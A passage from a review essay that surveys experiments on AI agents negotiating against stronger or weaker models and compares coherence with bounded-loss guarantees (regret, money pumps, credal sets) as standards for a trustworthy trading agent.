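People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. The survey could easily have missed a real preference, because at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

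Telling an agent to haggle aggressively made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices.

### Weak models in consumer negotiations

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had already found similar gaps between older models. They had nine models negotiate over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost.

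The study used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and estimated what a weak agent costs its user by comparing mismatched negotiations with ones in which DeepSeek-R1 bargained against itself.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail price | Change in average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2% |
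| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −7% |

Weak sellers lost much more than weak buyers, but the exact figures are uncertain because they cover only the 39 cases in which all seven pairs reached a deal. The average price was about $1.4 million, so expensive properties dominate the last column. The wholesale costs were also estimates by another model, GPT-4o.

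A second test isolates model size better. Zhu and colleagues had six versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, bargain with one another and with DeepSeek-R1. The larger versions generally got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

Some buyers lost money without facing a stronger opponent. When a seller asked about their budget, many revealed it, though they had been told not to unless necessary. The seller then asked for a price of about that amount, and some buyers paid more than the retail price. Buyers with large budgets also bargained less. Their average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller than that of buyers with the lowest budgets.

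### Larger gains, unequally shared

A weak agent might still benefit from a strong counterparty if they find better deals together. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, using more than 5,000 games and over 30 models. Groups of up to ten agents divided up items, negotiated treaties or decided how to fund public projects. The researchers measured a model's capability by its rating on LMArena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better.

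More capable models increased joint gains but also took more from weaker partners. Among current leading models, play shifted from fair to exploitative as capability increased. A more capable agent therefore does not reliably make both sides better off.

A thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), explains how to measure a fair share. For items and treaties, it uses the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains compared with no deal. If two agents divide $10 and get nothing without a deal, the fair share is $5 each, so an agent that gets $8 has $3 more than its fair share. For public projects, the thesis uses Lindahl cost sharing, in which those who value a project more pay more towards it.

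Both versions found that more capable models generally get better outcomes, but they differ on which games are most prone to exploitation. The thesis found the strongest signs of exploitation in item division and treaty bargaining, while the later paper found treaty bargaining more robust to capability gaps than the other two games.

### When the provider matters more than rank

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found a less orderly pattern in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. A seller makes goods for 30 each, and a buyer resells them for 60. The two sides agree on a quantity and a total payment, but only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The nine models tested were a flagship, a mid-tier and a baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

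More capable models again earned a larger joint profit. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the flagships achieved 99 percent of the possible joint profit and the baseline models 91 percent, ignoring the cost of delay. Capability also affected how two OpenAI models divided the profit. GPT-5.2 took 65 percent when it sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini and 52 percent when it bought from it.

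But the ranking broke down when flagships from different providers met. The table shows the buyer's share of the joint profit.

| Buyer | GPT-5.2 selling | Gemini-3-Pro selling | Qwen3-Max selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 61% | 91% |

As a buyer, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got a larger share than any other buyer against every seller, but as a seller it was the weakest against every buyer, so no single ranking of bargaining strength fits both roles. Liang and Xu conclude that a model's provider is a better predictor of who gains than its capability rank.

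The study's design supports only part of this conclusion. Matches between providers used only flagship models, and matches between capability levels used only one pair of OpenAI models. No strong model from one provider faced a weak model from another, so the study cannot show whether provider or capability matters more. It does show that a highly capable model can negotiate poorly in one of the two roles.

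The prompt mattered more than either factor. It gave both agents the rate at which each side's payoff would shrink with every round of delay. In negotiations between copies of the same model, buyers got 71 percent when the seller was the impatient side and 40 percent when the buyer was. Patience accounted for 90 percent of the variation in buyers' shares that the experimental factors explained, but those factors explained only about 15 percent of the total variation, so individual negotiations were hard to predict.

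### A small model trained to haggle

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters by trial and error. The training used products from Amazon, each with a budget for the buyer and a cost for the seller. For a deal at price P, with budget B and cost C, the buyer's score was

(B − P) / |B − C|

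If the budget exceeds the seller's cost, the score is 1 when the buyer pays only that cost and 0 when it spends its whole budget. A negotiation without a deal also scores 0. An offer above the budget ends the negotiation with a score of −1.

The buyer practised in about 30,000 negotiations. It first learned to open with very low offers, which led to deadlock. It then made more moderate offers, and finally returned to low ones while arguing well enough to keep the seller talking.

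In one test, the buyer model had $56 to spend on a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. Before training, the model opened at $50 and paid $56. After training, it opened at $10 and paid $30, which gave it 79 percent of the difference between the seller's cost and its own budget.

In the main test, the trained buyer scored 0.77 on average, compared with 0.01 before training. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort scored 0.40, and Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, scored 0.34. All three closed about the same share of deals, so the trained buyer scored higher because it got lower prices.

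The seller in this test was the same model the buyer had practised against, which probably helped. The trained buyer also did best against a GPT-5.4 seller it had never faced, but the published figures for that test are inconsistent. Its average score and its average share of the range in completed deals are both 0.41, even though a quarter of the negotiations failed. If the share is right, the score can be at most about 0.31, which is still well above the 0.18 that GPT-5.4 achieved as a buyer.

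A simple defence worked against the trained buyer. When Liu and colleagues told the seller to be stubborn and refuse almost every offer, the buyer's score fell to 0.12, though a seller this stubborn risks losing sales.

These negotiations concerned only price, so every dollar the buyer gained came from the seller. The sellers trained in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) bargained over several terms at once, so they could also have learned to find deals that were better for both sides. For the two largest, with 12 billion and 31 billion parameters, the outcome depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. At one rate, the buyer's loss was about 90 percent of the seller's gain, and the joint gains did not clearly change. At three times that rate, the buyer's loss was only about half of the seller's gain, and the joint gains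 rose.

### Reasoning for longer

Extra computation during the negotiation had much weaker effects than training. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that larger reasoning budgets did not reliably improve results. Liang and Xu varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5.2 and found that more effort led to faster agreement but did not change how the sides divided the profit. But both sides appear to have used the same setting in each negotiation, so this test could not measure any advantage from reasoning longer than an opponent.

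Liu and colleagues' main test comes closer because it includes five buyers both with and without reasoning against the same seller. In the table, "share" is the part of the range between cost and budget that the buyer captured in the deals it closed.

| Buyer | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning | Share without reasoning | Share with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
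| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-30B | −0.22 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Reasoning raised four of the five scores, mostly by preventing mistakes. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 closed 92 percent of possible deals instead of 84 percent, at almost the same prices. Qwen3-30B made offers above its budget in 6 percent of negotiations instead of 25 percent. Reasoning did not noticeably improve DeepSeek-V3.1's prices either.

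These experiments provide little evidence about bargaining with a counterparty that can solve problems the agent cannot. In the factoring example, both sides have the same information, and the stronger one calculates more from it. In these experiments, the most valuable fact is the other side's private limit, which no amount of calculation can reveal with certainty. A contract whose value depended on a hard computation might give the model that reasons longer a much larger advantage, but none of these studies tested such a contract.

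### Knowing what the other side wants

Useful information about an opponent does not always help a model. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car. The deal had ten terms, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date, and each side had private priorities. In some conditions, one or both sides received a ranked summary of the other's priorities.

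The table shows each side's score, from 0 (its walk-away point) to 1 (its ideal deal). Each condition had 100 negotiations.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer benefited. The seller's own result fell by less than two standard errors, which could be chance, but there is no sign that the information helped the seller.

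The model's written reasoning shows that it identified the other side's priorities. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70 percent of an informed buyer's statements about the seller's priorities were correct. Sellers then tended to accept buyers' preferences without asking for anything in return. For example, sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got almost the same price as those who did not.

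Cosentino and colleagues also required both sides to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. This did not make the deals more efficient, and among informed agents it raised the share of failed negotiations from 13 to 20 percent. The opening price predicted the final price much better than either side's priorities did. A counterparty could exploit this by making an extreme first offer, which takes no extra computing power.

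Calibrated forecasts would not protect an agent that keeps making free concessions either, because it would not be playing a best response to them.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, replaced the counterparty with a simulation that followed fixed, partly random rules. They could therefore calculate the best possible strategy against it and compare 13 models with that strategy. The models had to infer the simulation's price limit, urgency and bargaining style from its offers and messages.

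In negotiations where a deal was possible, the two best models, GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, captured about 77 and 76 percent as much of the available gain as the best strategy. Failed negotiations counted as zero. GPT-4o-mini, which closed only about half of the possible deals, captured 22 percent as much as the best strategy. A simple rule that moved 30 percent of the way towards its own limit with each new offer captured 43 percent as much.

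Zhang and colleagues then gave some models the exact probabilities of the simulation's hidden traits, updated every round. With these, Claude Opus 4.6 closed 18 percent of its gap to the best strategy, and Claude Opus 4.7 closed 1 percent. But Opus 4.7 matched the best strategy when it was given the traits themselves, so it could use information that was certain.

The models were not especially good at inference either. Their estimates of the hidden traits did not improve over ten rounds, and sometimes got worse. All 13 earned less when the simulation's messages contained genuine hints about its bargaining style. Friendly messages led them to concede too much, and pressure made their play erratic. The car negotiations therefore show the failure to use information more clearly, because the models' beliefs there were mostly right.

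### Bad deals and the option to walk away

The studies measure exploitation against very different baselines.

| Study | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Price of the same item when the other Claude model negotiates |
| Zhu and colleagues | Price when two strong models bargain |
| *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* | A fair share |
| Liang and Xu | The split predicted by game theory, and zero profit |
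| Liu and colleagues | No deal |
| *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* | Results with an untrained seller |
| Cosentino and colleagues | Results without information about the other side |
| Zhang and colleagues | The best possible strategy against the simulation |

The weaker agent could not have guaranteed itself most of these baselines. A Haiku seller that got $38 for a bike did worse than Opus, but a buyer could have refused to pay even that. Either side can refuse every offer, so an agent's security value is what it gets by walking away. None of the studies measured a Stackelberg value.

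Some models fell below their security value. Liang and Xu told every agent to reject unprofitable contracts, but 19 percent of negotiations between baseline models ended in a contract that gave one side an expected loss. The rate was 36 percent for GPT-4o-mini and zero for the flagship models. Both sides used the same model in these tests, so the losses did not require a stronger opponent.

In 29 of the 138 bad contracts, the seller accepted less than its production cost, which guaranteed a loss. In the other 109, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. A buyer can easily make this mistake by assuming it will sell everything it orders. If demand averages 40 units with a standard deviation of 10, a buyer that orders 40 will sell only about 36 on average, because it sells fewer when demand is low but cannot sell more when demand is high. It would earn 2,160 on average. A buyer that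 assumed it would sell all 40 would expect 2,400, so it might pay 2,300 and lose 140 on average.

These errors are the clearest cases of an agent losing money because it calculated too little, and they are easy to prevent. Liang and Xu recommend a separate program that checks the profit of every contract before the agent can accept it. If the program has the right cost and demand figures, the agent cannot accept an expected loss, however capable its counterparty is.

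But this protection can leave almost all of the gains to the other side. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, software blocked any sale below the seller's cost, so the seller kept its security value in every negotiation. In the deals it closed, the trained buyer still captured 84 percent of the range between the seller's cost and its own budget.

None of the studies tested an agent with a proven limit on its regret or calibration error. Such an agent would need many negotiations to benefit from those guarantees, and most of these experiments treated each negotiation as independent. They also gave the stronger side little chance to steer a learning opponent over time.

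## Bounded loss and coherence compared as standards for a trustworthy agent

Someone who lets an AI agent trade or negotiate for them could require it to be coherent or to have a limit on its losses. An agent can meet either standard without meeting the other. An agent that prices every outcome in the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … at 0.50 is coherent but loses every bet to someone who knows the pattern. The ticket agent that uses exponential weights has a limit on its losses, although its price of 0.50 is incoherent.

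| Question | Coherence | Bounded loss |
|---|---|---|
| What does it promise? | No set of bets at the agent's prices loses money in every possible case | The agent's shortfall from a stated baseline stays below a limit |
| Against whom? | Every bookie | Every opponent for regret bounds, but only those within a computing limit for logical induction and outcome indistinguishability |
| Over what period? | A single moment | Many rounds, and an unknown number for logical induction |
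| Can a bounded agent meet it? | Only in small or simple cases | Yes for regret and calibration, but the known logical inductor is far too slow |
| Can an outsider verify it? | Often, from the agent's prices alone | Partly, from a full record of play |

The guarantee of coherence applies against every bookie only because it is so weak. Coherence rules out sure losses, but a better-informed bookie can still win every bet.

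Coherence is easier to verify than bounded loss. A Dutch book proves that the agent's prices are incoherent, whatever happens later. To check an agent's regret, an outsider needs to know what all its other options would have paid. A record of low regret also covers only the opponents the agent has met. The guarantee against all opponents comes from a proof about the algorithm, so the outsider must also confirm that the agent runs it.

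### The case for coherence

Many important decisions, such as selling a company, happen only once. A regret bound of 0.03 per round over 10,000 rounds guarantees almost nothing about such a decision, but coherence applies to it directly. If an agent gives probability 0.50 to rain and 0.60 to no rain, we can tell it has made a mistake before we see the weather, because the two probabilities should add up to 1.

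Coherence also applies to how an agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent prices a ticket on a merger at 0.50. It expects a court ruling tomorrow and thinks a favourable and an unfavourable ruling are equally likely. It would reprice the ticket at 0.80 after a favourable ruling and 0.40 after an unfavourable one, so its expected future price is 0.60 rather than its current 0.50. A bookie can buy the ticket now for 0.50, bet the agent 0.20 at even odds that the ruling will be unfavourable, and sell the ticket back at the new price after the ruling. The bookie gains 0.10 whichever way the court rules.

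| Ruling | Gain from reselling the ticket | Gain on the side bet | Bookie's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | +0.30 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| Unfavourable | −0.10 | +0.20 | +0.10 |

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) shows how to detect this fault using only a model's own predictions and updates. It also shows that if the current and expected future probabilities differ by D, a bookie can take at most D/(1 + D) of the agent's initial wealth as a sure loss, under betting rules that cap liability. For a gap of 0.10, that is about 9 percent.

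Reason and colleagues then studied models that choose which data to collect next. Several standard ways of scoring the options agree for a coherent model, but for every approximate model in the study they often led to different choices. They call incoherence "a warning rather than a verdict" because how much the disagreement mattered depended mainly on the model's accuracy.

### Whether incoherent preferences must cost anything

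Coherence covers preferences as well as probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that, given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. The other two axioms, independence and continuity, concern how the agent ranks gambles.

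The usual defence of these axioms is the money-pump argument. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge it a penny for each swap. After three swaps, the agent has the item it started with and three fewer pennies. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, finds such arguments compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence.

Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another available strategy in some way the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, argues that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorem restricts an agent's probabilities but not its preferences.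 The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent between them, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

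An agent with such a gap might swap the egg for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up a dollar worse off. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. The agent gave up the egg, so it refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. Thornley shows that this policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one.

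A bounded agent facing a stronger counterparty may not know which offers are coming. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proves that a similar rule works under uncertainty. An agent that is wrong about future offers can still lose, but Petersen attributes the loss to the agent's ignorance, because an agent with complete preferences would go wrong in the same situations.

One reader replied to Thornley with a short theorem showing that an agent that cannot be money-pumped has no circular preferences. Thornley accepted the theorem but noted that it does not show the agent maximises expected utility. The reader agreed that completeness was open to question, but considered Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem too narrow, because plain-English summaries of theorems always leave out some assumptions. By the end, they disagreed mainly about wording and whether earlier writers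 had made a serious error.

Another objection is that once an agent commits to a plan, it will behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answers that choosing the album once does not reveal a preference for it, because the agent might choose the egg next time. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences violates transitivity if it never disfavours an option that cannot do worse. Thornley's proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive, so it would not apply to an agent that follows such a theory.

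These arguments support a weaker standard than full coherence. Circular preferences and inconsistent prices expose an agent to sure losses, but an agent that cannot compare two complicated options may be able to leave them unranked without losing anything.

### The case for bounded loss

Full coherence is also computationally demanding. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that maximising expected utility is intractable, and that an agent could satisfy the coherence axioms by no longer trying to achieve its original goals, even approximately.

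A regret bound limits the losses themselves, and a bounded agent can achieve one. The ticket agent's limit is about 167 over 10,000 tickets, while an agent that guessed a coherent price of 0 or 1 for each ticket would lose about 5,000. The bound holds even if the agent does not know what the counterparty can compute, as long as the agent's random choices stay unpredictable.

### One large bet

Suppose one of the 10,000 tickets pays 5,000 instead of 1. The bound for exponential weights is proportional to the largest possible payoff, so it rises from 167 to about 830,000. The agent could lose only about 7,500 even if it traded every ticket, so the bound is no longer informative.

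The large ticket alone could cost the agent 2,500. This averages only 0.25 per round, but it could still bankrupt the agent. Coherence would not protect against such a loss either, so the agent needs a separate limit on the size of any single bet.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent with low regret has to try unfamiliar options, since one of them might be much better than its current one. Suppose a trading agent earns 0.5 per round through its current broker. A new broker would earn it 0.9 per round if honest, but if dishonest would empty its account on first use, and the agent would earn nothing after that. The agent has 10,000 rounds and no way to investigate the new broker.

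If the agent never tries the new broker, it falls 4,000 short when the broker is honest, and if it tries the broker at once, it falls 5,000 short when the broker is dishonest. The best compromise is to try the broker immediately with probability 4/9 and otherwise never try it. The expected shortfall is then about 2,222, or 0.22 per round, whether or not the broker is honest, and this average does not fall as the number of rounds grows.

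External regret barely reflects the loss of the account, because every action pays 0 once the account is empty. The agent's external regret is therefore only the 0.5 it missed in the first round.

### Opponents that react

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that keeping the opponent's moves fixed, as external regret does, makes little sense when the opponent reacts to what the agent does. They propose policy regret, which compares the agent with what a fixed action would have earned if the agent had played it from the start. In terms of payoffs, the policy regret per round is

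(1/n) × [ max_a Σ_i u_i(a, …, a) − Σ_i u_i(a_1, …, a_i) ]

where the payoff u_i in round i can depend on all the agent's moves so far.

The difference can be large in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. The opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. An agent that betrays in all 1,000 rounds gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 999, for a total of 1,004. Its external regret is 0, because betraying earns more points against each of the opponent's actual moves. But if it had always cooperated, it would have earned 3,000 points, so its policy regret is 1,996.

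Low swap regret does not solve this problem, because swap regret also keeps the opponent's moves fixed.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Suppose the agent has ten actions. There must be at least one that it plays first with probability 1/10 or more. The opponent picks that action and makes every later round pay 0 if the agent opens with it, and 1 otherwise. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent gives up an expected payoff of at least about 1,000, which it could avoid by always playing any other action. Its external regret is still 0, because all its actions pay the same within each round.

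More computing power would not help the agent, because one random draw at the start decides the outcome. But if the opponent's memory is limited, the agent can protect itself by repeating each action for a block of rounds, so that the opponent's reaction to earlier actions fades. For two actions, a million rounds and an opponent that remembers one round, blocks of 47 rounds reduce the bound on policy regret to about 0.043 per round. The same learning rule without blocks has a bound on ordinary regret of about 0.003 per round.

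Low external regret still guarantees the agent nearly its security value in a repeated game with a fixed payoff table. The impossibility result matters more when the agent could gain from an opponent's cooperation, as in most bargaining.

### Degrees of incoherence

One could limit how incoherent an agent may be instead of demanding perfect coherence. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models for Degrees of Incoherence*, propose measuring incoherence by the rate of guaranteed loss. The raw loss is uninformative because doubling every bet doubles it, so they consider either the incoherent side's rate of loss or the other side's rate of profit.

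At the rain prices of 0.50 and 0.60, the agent is certain to lose 0.10 of the 1.10 it puts at risk, so its rate of loss is about 9 percent. The bookie risks 0.50 on one ticket and 0.40 on the other, so its rate of profit is about 11 percent.

In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019), the same three statisticians suggest using these rates as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics. But an agent that cannot factor a number also cannot calculate how incoherent its price for the factoring ticket is.

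Economists measure inconsistent purchases in a similar way. Suppose a shopper pays 11 for basket A when basket B costs 8, and later pays 9 for basket B when basket A costs 7. A trader could buy each basket when it is cheaper, for 15 in total, and sell both to the shopper for 20. The money pump index is the trader's profit divided by the shopper's spending, which here is 5/20, or 25 percent.

A full record of purchases can contain a huge number of such loops, and computing the exact average index over all of them is NP-hard. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives a polynomial-time estimate based on random sampling, which took seconds for 396 households with inconsistent purchases. An outsider can therefore estimate how severe an agent's inconsistency is from its choices, even when an exact calculation is impractical.

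The philosophers Julia Staffel and Glauber De Bona argue that bounded agents benefit from getting closer to coherence, even if they never reach it. Staffel shows that incoherent probabilities can always be nudged towards coherence in a way that makes them more accurate and reduces the possible sure loss, as Konek explains in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*. The table shows this for the rain prices, measuring inaccuracy by the sum of the two forecasts' squared errors.

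| Rain, no rain | Sure loss | Error if it rains | Error if it does not rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.610 | 0.410 |
| 0.475, 0.575 | 0.05 | 0.606 | 0.406 |
| 0.45, 0.55 | 0 | 0.605 | 0.405 |
| 0.40, 0.60 | 0 | 0.720 | 0.320 |

Lowering both prices equally improves accuracy whether or not it rains, though only slightly. The prices in the last row are also coherent, but they are less accurate than the original prices if it rains, so the direction of the correction matters. Konek argues that Staffel's approach needs a small adjustment, and would judge probabilities by how well they guide decisions instead of by the size of the possible sure loss.

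Babic objects that luck can have too much influence on which of two incoherent agents counts as more rational. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.10 to a theory and 0.95 to its negation, and updates each separately by Bayes' rule. The two probabilities add up to 1.05. Evidence that is four times as likely if the theory is true raises the total to about 1.13, while equally strong evidence against the theory lowers it to about 1.01. The agent reasons the same way in both cases, but the evidence determines whether it becomes more or less coherent.

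### Environments the agent cannot model exactly

An agent can also combine imprecise beliefs with a limit on regret. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy 2024) uses credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions the agent considers possible. Suppose an agent knows only that between 40 and 60 percent of the balls in an urn are red. It might pay up to 0.40 for a ticket that pays 1 if a red ball is drawn, and sell one for at least 0.60. It does not trade at prices in between, so its preferences are incomplete, but no bookie can use these prices to guarantee it a loss.

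In Kosoy's setting, each action has its own credal set. The agent starts with a list of hypotheses about these sets, one of which is true. In every round it picks an action x, and then an adversary picks any distribution P from that action's true credal set. The baseline is the best payoff the agent could guarantee if it knew the true sets:

V* = max_x min_P E[ r(x, y) ]

where y is an outcome drawn from P and r is the reward. Over T rounds, the regret is T × V* minus the agent's expected total reward.

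One of Kosoy's examples is a system that controls traffic lights. Residents make a fixed average number of trips to the beach and the cinema combined, but the split between the two changes unpredictably and may depend on the lights. The system can learn the total and prepare for the worst split. Its regret grows like √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, even though it never learns to predict the residents' choices.

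A similar approach could help an agent that faces a stronger counterparty. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that learning methods often assume the agent's hypotheses include an exact model of its environment. This assumption fails when the environment contains other agents at least as powerful as the learner. An agent that uses credal sets needs to know only some constraints on what the others will do.

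Kosoy and Pathak also give a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order √T, again ignoring logarithmic factors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the improvement from their earlier rate of T^(2/3). The algorithm keeps an estimate of the constraints and picks the action with the best worst-case reward under that estimate, with a penalty for outcomes that do not fit the estimate. It repeats the action until the average outcome departs too far from the estimate, then updates the estimate and chooses again. It makes only about log T such updates.

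The algorithm requires linear constraints and ball-shaped sets of actions and outcomes. If the set of outcomes is instead a simplex, as it is when the outcomes are probability distributions over finitely many results, the problem becomes NP-hard. Even an agent that knows the true constraints then cannot always find the best action efficiently, unless P = NP.

The guarantee can also hold for an agent that earns nothing. Arora, Dekel and Tewari's opponent can make every later round yield 0. If the credal sets allow for such behaviour, the worst-case value V* is 0, so the agent has no regret even if it earns nothing. Kosoy's original setting has no lasting states, such as an empty account. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to some problems that do have them, but does not show that a bounded agent could run the resulting methods efficiently.
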